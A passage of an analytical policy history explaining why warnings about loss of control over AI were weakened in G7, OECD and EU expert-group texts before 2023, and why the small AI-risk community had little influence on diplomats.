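Although a narrow mandate can keep a subject out of a text before drafting begins, concerns close to catastrophic AI risk did get into two official drafts. In 2016 Japan proposed to the G7 that humans should be able to control AI systems, and in 2018 experts advising the European Commission wrote about AI that might improve itself until it no longer shared human values. Both passages became weaker as more people had to accept them. Later drafters can't simply have overlooked the concern, because earlier drafts had raised it.

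### Japan's proposal to the G7

The Japanese government's initial plan was quite forceful. As The Nation described it before the Takamatsu meeting, the guidelines would probably call for AI programs that posed no danger to human life and could resist cyberattacks. If a program got out of control, people had to be able to stop it in an emergency and "correct wrong trains of thought". The government was not hostile to AI. An expert panel at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications had estimated that AI would be worth 121 trillion yen to Japan around 2045, or about $1.1 trillion at the exchange rate of the time.

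The ministers received a milder document, a one-page handout from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications titled *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It listed eight principles: transparency, user assistance, controllability, security, safety, privacy, ethics and accountability. The third read "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans", but the handout included no emergency stop and no duty to comply. Japan asked the other governments only to begin discussing an international guideline, and offered the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a model.

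A one-line principle can mean several things. Someone worried about superintelligence could read it as a demand not to build such a system until people knew how to control it, while a manufacturer could read it as requiring an off switch on a factory robot. This vagueness might have helped, because ministers who disagreed about superintelligence could all have accepted the same sentence.

*Results of G-7 Ministerial Conference on Information and Communications Technology* (2016), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, records only a Japanese proposal for a joint study of the social and economic influence of AI networks, which would lead to a discussion of principles. It does not mention controllability or report that any minister objected to it. The G7 adopted no AI principles that year, so controllability went no further than the other seven proposed principles.

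### The 2017 version and the OECD

A conference under the same Japanese ministry produced a fuller version in 2017. According to the OECD's *AI R&D Guidelines*, a summary of that document, Japan wrote it as a basis for discussions at the G7 and the OECD. It had nine principles, with a new one on collaboration at the top, and controllability was still third. But the wording had changed:

| Principle | 2016 proposal | 2017 guidelines |
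|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Ensure that people can explain and verify the system's behaviour | "Pay attention to" verifiability and explainability |
| Controllability | Ensure that humans can control the system | "Pay attention to" controllability |
| Security | Ensure that the system is robust and dependable | "Pay attention to" security |
| Safety | Give consideration to avoiding danger to lives and bodies | Take into consideration that systems should not harm life, body or property |
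| Privacy | Give consideration to not infringing privacy | Take into consideration that systems should not infringe privacy |

The three principles that had begun with "ensuring" became matters for developers to "pay attention to", while the two that had only called for consideration barely changed. The difference matters most for the control principle, which also lost the words "by humans". A developer who must ensure that people can control a system has to hold it back if they can't, but one who must only pay attention to controllability can study the problem, fail to solve it and release the system anyway.

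The wording on transparency and security was weakened as much as the wording on controllability, so this looks like a general effort to ask less of developers. It could have happened without anyone rejecting the idea that people might lose control of AI. It is unclear who wanted the softer wording, but developers had an obvious interest in it, as did a government that hoped other countries would accept the text.

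When the OECD adopted its own principles in 2019, controllability was no longer among them. The closest phrase, "capacity for human determination", concerned decisions that affect people's rights. The OECD's experts and delegates may have considered Japan's wording and rejected it, or they may never have discussed it closely. Japan doesn't seem to have fought for it, even though it chaired the G20 that year and brought the OECD's text to the other members. The Japanese case is therefore better evidence that the concern faded as Japan stopped pressing it than that anyone deliberately deleted it.

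The idea came back in the OECD's 2024 clause on overriding and repairing AI systems, which resembles the emergency stops and corrections that The Nation described eight years earlier.

### The European draft of December 2018

The European case is clearer because the draft and final text are both public and several participants have described the argument. The European Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018 and asked them for ethics guidelines within nine months. The main inside account is Smuha (2019), *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer, coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the discussions well but had some reason to present them favourably.

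The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. One section listed five "critical concerns raised by AI". Four were about uses that already existed or were under development: identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for human, the scoring of citizens, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was headed "Potential longer-term concerns".

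In that passage, the experts first pointed out that all existing AI was limited to particular domains and needed skilled people to specify its targets. Looking further ahead, they wrote, "critical long-term concerns can be identified – which are by their very nature speculative". They thought the probability of such scenarios might be very low but the harm could in some instances be very high. They gave three examples:

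- AI systems with subjective experience, which might suffer in large numbers or need rights;
- "artificial moral agents", which would reach their own moral judgments and act on them, and so might take responsibility out of human hands;
- AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision.

The last of these is a version of Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines. The experts explained in a footnote that such a system "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them". Nothing would guarantee that the goals stayed the same from one generation to the next. The experts described how people could build a system carefully and still lose control of it, though they did not mention extinction. None of the principles that governments adopted in this period went so far.

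They asked for very little. They wanted people to keep these possibilities in mind and invest in reducing the uncertainty about them. They also wanted research on self-improving AGI to meet safety conditions, but they did not propose a ban.

However, the passage weakened its case by tying loss of control to machine consciousness. A reader could take self-improving AI seriously and still think conscious machines had no place in guidelines for companies. Anyone who disliked any of the three examples had a reason to oppose the passage, so it probably drew more opponents than a paragraph on control alone would have.

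The group called the passage "highly controversial" among its own members and asked the public for views on it. The members had also failed to agree on the section as a whole, including the concerns about existing uses of AI.

### What the public consultation added

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The experts had asked outsiders to help resolve their disagreement over whether to include AGI and artificial moral agents. Smuha writes that the comments conflicted on several topics, and that the most striking split was over this same question.

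One opponent was the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI. Its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) asked the group to leave the passage out because the concerns were "closer to science fiction than science". It quoted a robotics executive who compared the chance of a scientist building Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, to the chance of someone accidentally building a space station from Lego. If the group kept the passage, the Center wanted a matching one on AI's long-term benefits. The Center also objected to much else in the draft, including its transparency and explainability requirements and its generally negative tone, so it would probably have opposed most warnings about AI.

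Support might have come from CSER, the Cambridge centre on existential risk. Two of its researchers, Avin and Belfield, sent the group detailed advice, drawn mostly from a 2018 report on how criminals, terrorists and states could misuse AI within five years. They suggested proving mathematically that a system will behave as intended, paying experts to find weaknesses by attacking systems, building security features into AI chips, and protecting whistleblowers. They also wanted better tracking of AI progress and thought it might sometimes be right to monitor the hardware, talent, code and data that AI depends on.

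Several of these measures would help against loss of control as well as misuse. But the two researchers did not defend the passage on longer-term concerns, although the group had specifically asked for views on it. Their only comment on such fears was that the "robot apocalypse" story had obvious shortcomings, as did the opposite story of an automated utopia. They recommended a more balanced account of AI as a technology with good and bad uses.

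This may have been a sensible tactic, because they had consulted several European governments on the misuse report, and practical advice on security was easier to accept than a warning about AGI. Even so, the group did not grant their request to keep robustness and safety as separate requirements. It later merged them when it cut its list from ten requirements to seven. Their choice also meant that an institute founded to study existential risk said nothing in favour of the draft's only passage on the subject.

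Governments don't appear to have helped either. The experts met representatives of member states in Brussels on 22 January. According to *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"*, a European Commission blog post on the meeting, they mainly discussed the guidelines' legal status, their practical use and European competitiveness. Everyone agreed that the guidelines should not hinder innovation. The post mentions no discussion of long-term risk.

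### The last meeting and the final text

The experts argued about AGI and artificial moral agents "until the last hour of the last meeting", as Smuha puts it. No other subject caused as much discussion. She adds that members widely accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed on whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher of mind, was a member of the group and one of the main supporters of the passage. In slides dated 19 March, the last day of that meeting, he listed AGI and artificial consciousness among the issues the guidelines had left unsolved, and called the text "short-sighted" (Metzinger 2019). Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, writes that he and Metzinger worked on wording together near the end of the process, but that it did not get into the final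 version.

The group presented its final text on 8 April 2019 (European Commission, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, 2019). It kept a short passage on longer-term concerns. The opening was almost the same as in the December draft, but the concerns that could be "identified" then could now only be "hypothesized". The experts replaced the call to invest in reducing the uncertainty with a call for regular assessments. They also moved AGI, artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents from the main text to a footnote, together with superintelligence and "transformative AI". There they wrote that some people considered these examples of long-term concerns, while "many others believe these to be unrealistic".

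The most serious loss between the December draft and the April version was the explanation of how a self-improving system might lose alignment with human values. Without it, an official could no longer learn why some researchers feared losing control of AI, only that some people worried about AGI and that many others thought they were wrong to.

The final wording closely follows the disagreement Smuha describes. Members agreed that long-term risks deserve assessment, and that point stayed in the main text. The disputed point went into the footnote.

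The group kept the subject of long-term risks but removed nearly all the reasons for taking it seriously. Some accounts at the time exaggerated this change. Klöver and Fanta wrote in *No red lines* that the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely apart from the footnote. Metzinger wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

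### Industry and the red lines

Metzinger and other critics also accused companies of weakening the guidelines. The available evidence suggests that this complaint was separate from the dispute over AGI, so it is not good evidence that industry removed the warning about long-term risk.

The dispute with industry was about "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. According to Klöver and Fanta, the group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define them. The two organised workshops and chose a handful of uses, including autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI that operates in disguise. Industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl,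 head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

Industry was well represented. Metzinger counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta counted 26 from industry, half the group, by including lobbying associations.

The four uses they reported matched the first four "critical concerns" in the December draft. The red lines had therefore lost at least their prominence before the consultation began, whereas the group cut most of the passage on AGI after it. Later texts also kept more of the red lines than of the AGI passage. Under the final guidelines, developers should not proceed with a system in its current form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, and some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute. In June 2019 the same experts recommended that the EU explore binding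 rules on the critical concerns, and two years later the Commission proposed to ban social scoring by governments. Laws can prohibit a specific use of AI quite easily, but the passage on long-term risk contained no such use.

### Who objected to the passage on long-term risk

The best-known opponents of the long-term passage were academics. Klöver and Fanta reported that Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi had threatened to withdraw from the group if the concerns remained in the document. Klöver and Fanta interviewed Metzinger and other members but did not say who told them about the threats, and they printed no response from Dignum or Floridi. Their account is plausible but should be treated with some caution.

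Smuha does not mention the threats, but she supports the broader point. She writes that on the most controversial questions, including AGI, members often did not divide by stakeholder group. If industry had led the opposition to the passage, she would presumably have seen companies on one side and academics and campaigners on the other.

Floridi's general view was well known. In a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, he argued that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that worrying about them distracted people from real problems. Someone who believes this would see even a carefully hedged paragraph on self-improving AGI in an official document as a mistake that could mislead the public. Dignum's reasons for objecting are less clear.

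A threat from Floridi and Dignum would have carried unusual weight. The December draft took its five ethical principles from a 2018 paper by a project called AI4People, with Floridi as lead author and Dignum as a co-author. Metzinger counted only four philosophers among the group's 52 members. An ethics document would have been much harder to defend if two of the people behind its principles had publicly walked out.

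Industry may still have helped get the warning about AGI removed. Companies that disliked the draft's negative tone had no reason to defend the warning, and the Center for Data Innovation asked for its removal. But the passage would probably have been cut even if the group had had no corporate members, since the reported threats came from elsewhere.

### Why deleting was easier than inserting

The group's rules called for it to adopt its documents by consensus. Smuha argues that this prevented any stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. That is true of adding text, because a company or campaigner who wants a new paragraph has to persuade everyone else. But consensus gives less protection against removing text, since a few determined people can get a paragraph cut by refusing to accept it.

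In practice, the rule gives opponents of a contested passage several advantages, even though Metzinger could refuse to sign a document without the passage just as Dignum and Floridi could refuse to sign one with it.

A signature usually endorses what is in a text, so members who think a paragraph is false may feel unable to sign, while those who want a missing paragraph added can sign honestly if they agree with the rest. Metzinger thought the guidelines were too weak, but also the best in the world on the subject. He had a good deal to lose by refusing, and he signed, as every member did.

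The deadline also helped the opponents. After months of argument, the group could delete a sentence quickly, but it had to agree on every word of a replacement. As the dispute went on, cutting the passage or moving it to a footnote became more attractive.

The size of a group also matters, because a minority view can decide what a large group leaves out. As an invented example, suppose that each of 52 members independently has a 3% chance of objecting strongly enough to block a passage. The chance that nobody blocks it is 0.97^52, or about 21%, so a passage that nearly every member would accept would fail about four times in five. Real members influence each other and give way under pressure, so the figure is only an illustration.

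This would explain why doubts about AGI weakened joint texts much more than national ones. When British ministers wrote about non-aligned AGI in 2021, they needed agreement only within their own government. It would also explain why fairness and privacy did well in joint texts, since hardly anyone would refuse to sign a document because it opposed discrimination.

This explanation calls for some caution because Dignum and Floridi had no formal veto. The experts' rules allowed a vote if they could not reach consensus, and any member could write a dissenting opinion. The group could have outvoted the two and accepted their departure, or Metzinger could have published a dissent on long-term risk without blocking anything, but neither happened.

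The opponents also may not have been a minority. According to the final footnote, "some" people take AGI seriously as a concern and "many others" do not. If the members were divided in the same way, most may have opposed the original passage, which would then have lost an ordinary vote too. Nobody has published a count. The reported threats are consistent with a determined minority having removed the passage, but they don't prove it.

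Finally, the experts were advisers appointed by the Commission, not diplomats, and what they wrote didn't bind any government. Consensus usually binds states more tightly, but states can also trade concessions across unrelated subjects, which a group of ethicists and engineers can't do.

### Whether the OECD and UNESCO did the same

Nothing comparable has been found from the OECD or UNESCO. Japan's 2017 draft is the nearest thing to an earlier version of the OECD text, and no known record shows a delegate asking to remove its principle of controllability. The OECD's experts, or governments later, could have rejected a contested sentence, but just as possibly nobody proposed one.

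UNESCO's member states kept their sentence about AI's long-term challenge to how people understand themselves, so negotiation among many states evidently didn't remove every long-term concern. But governments could accept that sentence without believing that anyone would ever build AGI, and sceptics had much less to object to in it than in a claim that AI might escape human control.

Consensus alone also can't explain the change after 2022, because the OECD still worked by agreement when it added its clause on overriding AI systems in 2024. The number of governments willing to object, or the strength of their objections, must have changed. In the invented example, if each member's chance of blocking a passage falls from 3% to 0.5%, the passage's chance of surviving rises from 21% to about 77%. A fairly small shift in opinion among the most sceptical members can therefore suddenly change what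 a large group can agree to write.

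## The weak position of the people who warned of catastrophe

A few committee members can save a contested passage if ministries, companies or campaigners outside the committee also want it. The people who defended warnings about AGI had almost no such support. Few researchers, institutes and funders worked on catastrophic AI risk before 2023, and very few of them dealt with diplomats.

### People and money

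*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post for AI Impacts by the Oxford researcher Sebastian Farquhar, added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. They spent $1.75 million in 2014, almost all of it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at MIRI. The total rose to about $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, when more than 50 organisations had some programme on the subject. About 70% of the 2016 money went to technical research, about $1.5 million to work on strategy, and about $170,000 to outreach of every kind. Farquhar warned that the figures were rough, especially those for companies.

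Spending grew quickly after that. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites one estimate that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019 and another, by Toby Ord, of $10 million to $50 million from all sources in 2020.

The number of people working on AI safety stayed low. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) counted organisation by organisation and estimated that the field had about 300 full-time technical researchers and 100 people doing everything else, including governance and policy. The second figure may be too high. One commenter thought 55 was closer, because several of the organisations worked mainly on other subjects. The non-technical list consists of university centres, think tanks, funders and the policy staff of OpenAI and DeepMind, nearly all of them in the United States or Britain. No organisation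 on it specialised in the UN or diplomacy.

### Philosophers, forums and donors

The Future of Humanity Institute belonged to Oxford's philosophy faculty. Many other researchers published on internet forums, and McAleese found some of the people he counted by listing everyone who had recently posted on one of them. Much of the money came from people who had made fortunes in technology. Elon Musk paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's first research grants, and Open Philanthropy, which became the field's main funder, drew on the fortune of a Facebook co-founder.

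The people who warned of catastrophe had little to offer that a foreign ministry could use, though this doesn't make their arguments worse. Diplomats tend to listen to outsiders who bring evidence from affected countries, legal drafting, the support of other governments or pressure from voters at home. A philosopher warning about AI that didn't exist yet brought none of these. Officials also can't easily cite a forum post in a briefing for a minister.

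People in the field knew about some of these gaps. In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment for the Future of Humanity Institute, listed high-level experience of diplomacy and international governance among the expertise the field needed, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky had noted that few people at the organisations working on AI risk had much experience of mainstream AI research. Hinton, LeCun and other leading scientists had signed the 2015 open letter, but signing it required far less involvement than years of committee work would have.

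### Carpenter's research on how campaigns choose causes

Outsiders can get round this problem by persuading an established organisation to adopt their cause. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked why campaigners have won bans on some weapons while ignoring at least as many comparable ones. She argued that much depends on a few highly connected organisations, more than on states or the activists who first promote an issue. If one of these organisations takes up a cause, smaller groups treat it as serious. If it declines, the cause may fail to gain support, however good the arguments are.

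Her most relevant example is autonomous weapons. *The Politics of Advocacy*, in World Politics Review, describes how activists lobbied Human Rights Watch and similar organisations from 2004 but got little attention until 2012, when Human Rights Watch took the lead and organisations that had avoided the subject readily joined. The following year, governments agreed to discuss the weapons, even though they did not yet exist and the public had barely heard of them.

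For *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) ran focus groups with people who worked on human security to find out how such organisations choose issues. The participants mentioned five influences: who is promoting the issue, what the adopting organisation is like, the wider politics, the issue itself, and relations among organisations in the network. According to a summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, participants stressed what donors, governments and the media cared about when asked in general terms. When asked about particular neglected issues, however, they said that some did not belong on the agenda because they were too controversial, too hard to measure, or in conflict with causes the network already championed.

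Catastrophic AI risk would have done badly on all three counts. AI researchers disagreed about it, and estimates of its likelihood varied with the wording of survey questions. Organisations already working on surveillance, discrimination or autonomous weapons may also have feared that talk of superintelligence would make their own warnings sound fanciful.

Human Rights Watch was the obvious candidate to raise catastrophic AI risk at the UN, since it was already campaigning there against autonomous weapons, another future danger from AI. But autonomous weapons fitted its existing work. They raised questions under the laws of war, and campaigners could ask for a ban, as they had with landmines. Loss of control over AI had no comparable body of law, and campaigners had no agreed request to make about it. The Pugwash conferences, which bring scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons and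 other threats, might have been a better fit. *Existential Risk* (2017), a Global Priorities Project report funded by Finland's foreign ministry, suggested Pugwash and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as groups that could write or distribute reports on existential risks.

There is no known case of one of these organisations refusing a request from the risk community to lead a campaign on loss of control. So although Carpenter's research gives good reason to think such a request would have been difficult, it can't show that gatekeepers blocked the subject.

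### The UN side event of October 2015

The community did get some direct access to governments, and the earliest notable case came before the G7 had discussed AI. On 7 October 2015, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke at UN headquarters in New York at a side event, a meeting that a delegation holds alongside the official programme. Georgia's mission organised the event with UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) recorded 130 participants from more than 65 countries, probably more people than worked full-time on the non-technical side of AI risk seven years later.

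Most of them had presumably come for the main subject, national plans for dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Georgia wanted to share its experience as the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support. The briefing on AI was an addition. Tegmark (2015) writes in *AI safety at the United Nations* that he and Bostrom had been asked to talk about how to avoid AI risk. He had never been to the UN before. His talk starts almost two hours into the video, and Bostrom's starts twenty minutes after that.

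UNICRI's own concern was that terrorists might use autonomous robots to deliver chemical or nuclear material. This is a reasonable worry for an institute that works on crime, but it differs greatly from the loss of control that Bostrom had described in *Superintelligence*.

The event did have consequences. In December 2015 Georgia's ambassador, speaking as chair of a group of states concerned with the same materials, called for more international awareness of the "current and future capabilities" of AI. UNICRI also created a Centre on AI and Robotics to inform policymakers about risks and benefits (UNICRI 2016). For the next event in the series, in October 2016, the organisers invited a speaker from 1QBit, a quantum computing company. Two philosophically minded professors with one afternoon at the UN had helped start a lasting programme on AI, but it dealt mostly with security and crime.

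### Finland's report and the British parliament

The 2017 report for Finland was a much better opportunity, because a foreign ministry was paying researchers to tell it what governments should do about existential risk. Farquhar, the lead author, and his colleagues collected 107 proposals with help from workshops in Oxford and at the ministry in Helsinki. They developed 17 of these, then narrowed them to six and finally to three. They recommended rules for geoengineering research, international exercises for engineered pandemics, and efforts to draw attention to existential risk in general.

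Farquhar and his colleagues gave AI about half a page in the report. They wrote that superintelligence could itself be an existential risk if it arrived before researchers had solved certain technical problems, but none of the 17 proposals they developed was specifically about AI. When they launched the report at the Finnish embassy in London, Oxford's press release, *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017), listed pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war among the most pressing risks and did not mention AI.

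The researchers can't simply have forgotten AI, since Farquhar published his count of AI safety budgets less than three weeks later. Their method may partly explain the omission, because they dropped proposals that were too general to suggest a clear course of action or that mattered mainly to one research community. In 2017 most ideas about AI safety probably failed one of these tests. Pandemics also had the World Health Organization, which could run an exercise the next year. Whatever the reason, it was the researchers, not diplomats, who left AI out of the recommendations.

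CSER, the Cambridge centre, had more regular contact with politicians. It supported the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of British MPs and peers that grew out of work by Cambridge students. The group focused on long-term thinking in general and had no formal power. It may have helped to make catastrophic AI risk a respectable subject in London before ministers wrote about non-aligned AGI in 2021, but this is unproven.

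### Seats on advisory bodies

Some members of the community did more than give talks and write reports. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and CSER, was one of the 52 experts on the European Commission's AI group. This gave him a formal say in the group's guidelines, but the group cut most of the passage on long-term risk from them. It is unclear what he argued in the meetings. CSER announced the final text approvingly on the day it came out, listing the seven requirements for trustworthy AI and noting that the *Financial Times* and many people in AI ethics had welcomed them.

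Toby Ord's advice to the UN on "Our Common Agenda" probably had more effect than Tallinn's efforts, partly because Ord was advising a single office, while Tallinn had to persuade 51 colleagues.

### Why the community avoided governments

Much of this weakness was deliberate. For years, many of the people most worried about AI thought that warning governments would do more harm than good, and they wrote down their reasons.

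The fullest statement came from the main funder, Open Philanthropy. In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that it would make the subject a major priority. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI as transformative as the industrial revolution within 20 years. Even so, he thought that regulating AI at that time would "probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", because it could slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He worried that paying people to think about misuse would give them an incentive to draw attention to it, which would bring on bad regulation. Publicity could also turn AI researchers, whose help he needed, against the whole subject. He was interested in funding public analysis of when governments should step in, even if the answer for the foreseeable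 future was that they shouldn't.

Karnofsky preferred technical research partly because it would be useful no matter when AGI arrived. A law written for the wrong kind of system might do more harm than having no law.

Others were cautious for similar reasons. In February 2017 Farquhar said outreach was lacking because all the organisations were "stepping carefully" to avoid framing the issue badly, though he thought somebody should perhaps fill the gap. In the Finnish report, he and his colleagues warned that efforts to raise awareness are very hard to take back. In a September 2017 post, Flynn described a "wide consensus in the community" against proposing concrete policy too early, apart from a few robust recommendations. Nobody could yet answer questions such as whether governments should spend more on AI research or hold developers strictly liable for accidents, he wrote. He argued that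 laws are hard to reverse and that an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He advised people to build careers in influential places and be ready to act once the strategy was clear. The post is now labelled as one he no longer endorses.

The caution lasted until the end of 2022. On 22 December, Grace (2022) wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people worried about extinction had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing AI down, and agreed that it had been close to taboo. The reasons she had heard included that slowing down might hand the lead to less careful countries or companies, that regulators would not understand the technology, and that campaigning would offend friends at the AI companies whose goodwill the community valued. Grace found it odd that people who would try to design a safe superintelligence thought it too ambitious to seek an agreement not to build a dangerous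 one. She was describing her own part of the community, and acknowledged that things might be different in Washington.

Some of these reasons were good. In 2016 regulators had little to regulate, and a clumsy warning might well have annoyed the researchers whose cooperation mattered most. But the caution was also convenient for a field moving closer to AI companies. Farquhar had noted that several key researchers left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, and it is unpleasant to criticise the work of an employer or a friend.

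Not everyone held back. The Future of Life Institute published open letters, Bostrom accepted the invitation to the UN, and a few academics designed treaties. Opinion later shifted in favour of advocacy. MIRI, which had spent two decades mostly on technical problems, reported in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt frontier AI development.

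### Whether such a group deserved a hearing

Some critics would say that diplomats were right to give these people little attention, because a small, rich and mostly British and American group should not speak for humanity. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, made a version of this case in their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, arguing that the field's most influential approach relied on an unrepresentative moral worldview.

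Much of this criticism is fair. A handful of donors decided which questions got funding, and some, like Musk, also funded AI development. Karnofsky himself listed the risk that he was in an "echo chamber" of close advisers and fellow effective altruists. The moral argument was also unusual. In the Finnish report, Farquhar and his colleagues argued that because the future could be so long, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction has enormous expected value, though they conceded that people can reasonably reject this. A minister from a poor country could fairly ask why such a calculation should come before debt or hunger.

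But a government doesn't need that calculation to care about extinction, which would kill everyone now alive, including people in poor countries. The concern was also less peculiar to the group than the critics suggest, since the surveys showed that many AI researchers outside the group shared it to some degree. Karnofsky spoke to 25 AI researchers in early 2016. He made a special effort to find sceptics but met fewer strong ones than he had expected, although a few likely sceptics declined to talk.

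The criticism is a strong reason not to let such a group choose the world's AI policy, but it does little to justify ignoring them. If the problem was that too few countries had a say, a discussion at the UN would have been one of the better remedies.

### How much marginality explains

The community's position explains the slow start well. A hundred people, almost none of them diplomats, could not follow the G7, the G20, the OECD, UNESCO and the Council of Europe at once, let alone draft text for each and find a government to propose it. Farquhar and his colleagues pointed out in 2017 that even a narrow treaty protocol on blinding laser weapons took 12 years to come into force after a state first raised it.

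However, lack of access doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, because the subject mostly did no better where the community had access. UNICRI took up the threat from terrorists instead. The White House and the EU's expert group both considered the warnings about AGI but played them down. In these cases the people in charge had heard the warning, but too few of them were persuaded.

Growth in the community doesn't explain the 2023 breakthrough either. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese's update of his count, put the number of non-technical staff at about 500, five times the 2022 figure, while technical staff had only doubled. Much of that hiring probably followed the new interest from governments. The community was still tiny when ministers began to discuss loss of control, and its longstanding members had the same backgrounds as before. Tallinn, who had been one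 of 52 members of the expert group in Brussels, joined the UN's advisory body on AI in October 2023.

By then the community had gained allies with more authority, above all Hinton and Bengio. They gave the subject roughly the standing among scientists that Human Rights Watch had given autonomous weapons among campaigners. The community could have looked for such a sponsor earlier. In 2017 Farquhar and his colleagues wrote that an advocacy group on existential risk, founded by experts from the international community, would be very valuable and could probably find private funding, so a lack of money was probably not the obstacle. Few people with the right experience were available, and many funders did not yet want governments to act.

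## Fear of ridicule, and how asteroid risk overcame it

An official who brought up human extinction by machines in 2018 could easily have sounded as if they had taken the idea from a film. People who work on asteroid impacts call this problem the giggle factor, meaning that officials avoid raising a subject because it tends to draw laughter. Hinton and Bengio made AI risk safer to raise when they spoke out in 2023, because an official who repeats a warning from a Turing Award winner is unlikely to look foolish.

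Fear of ridicule is different from doubt about the danger. An official might think that AI has a 5% chance of ending extremely badly, as the typical AI researcher did, and still leave the risk out of a speech because of how colleagues would react.

Diplomats have more to lose from ridicule than professors do. They speak for a state, so a remark that sounds silly embarrasses their government. They also deal with the same colleagues on many subjects, so a reputation for talking about killer robots would hurt a delegate who needs support on trade or a budget next month. A professor whom diplomats laugh at still has colleagues who take the subject seriously.

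### Evidence from AI policy meetings

The most direct testimony comes from Jack Clark of Anthropic, who published a list of observations about AI policy in August 2022. He wrote that people in most AI policy meetings frowned on the idea of building "general" and "intelligent" things. He thought many of them assumed that no machine learning system could be really smart, and that they did not change their minds as AI improved. He also complained that people at most policy forums gave canned statements and thanked one another. An official who wants to raise an odd idea at a meeting like that has to write it down beforehand and usually get it past superiors.

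This is weak evidence, because Clark gave one insider's impression, named no meetings, and did not say how many of them involved several governments. Frowning is also milder than laughter, and he attributed it mostly to disbelief. He also blamed the poor reception on the lack of a precise definition of AGI, which tended to make discussions of it pointless, and on some people who worked on long-term dangers and alienated everyone else by ignoring the harm AI was already doing.

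Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 essay, excerpted on an internet forum in *Difficulties of Eschatological policy making* (Noosphere89, 2025). He wrote that people who fear AI could end the world often don't recognise "how completely crazy they sound". He imagined a senior policymaker who spends the morning thinking about a land war in Europe, inflation and terrorist plots, and then hears from an earnest young person with a PhD that "something akin to god is coming in two years". The essay explains the problem well, but it isn't independent support for Clark's earlier account.

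Other officials showed the same attitude. In November 2017, Amandeep Gill, India's disarmament ambassador and chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, told the press that "the robots are not taking over the world. Humans are still in charge." He was trying to calm a heated debate about weapons, and he could treat a robot takeover as obviously absurd. The White House linked runaway AI to science fiction, and even CSER's researchers distanced themselves from the "robot apocalypse" story. All of them may have been giving their honest opinion, but a delegate who heard such remarks would have learned that the subject was slightly embarrassing.

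### Boris Johnson at the United Nations

The best-known mention of catastrophic AI risk at the UN before 2023 was a joke by the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, in a speech about technology to the General Assembly on 24 September 2019. Most of the speech concerned surveillance, data ownership and algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage. Johnson (2019, *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*) asked in one sentence whether AI would mean helpful robots caring for the old or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He then wondered whether synthetic biology would bring "terrifying limbless chickens to our tables". He later rejected "anti-scientific pessimism" and invited governments to a summit in London the following year to work on common principles for new technology.

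Journalists mostly treated the speech as a curiosity. An AFP report in Arab News, *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019), described "laughs and baffled looks" in a largely deserted hall. The Associated Press called the speech a "caffeinated screed" (Egypt Independent's *Johnson*), and Gizmodo thought the delegates looked both amused and concerned. UN News was more respectful, but its *UK’s Johnson warns of dystopian digital future* (2019) described the speech as mainly about the threat of AI "run amok", which exaggerated how much of it dealt with AI escaping control.

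This episode is only limited evidence. Johnson meant to be funny, and the one laugh that AFP linked to a particular line followed a joke about Brexit. Reporters also had another reason to find the occasion strange, because Britain's highest court had ruled that day that he had suspended parliament unlawfully.

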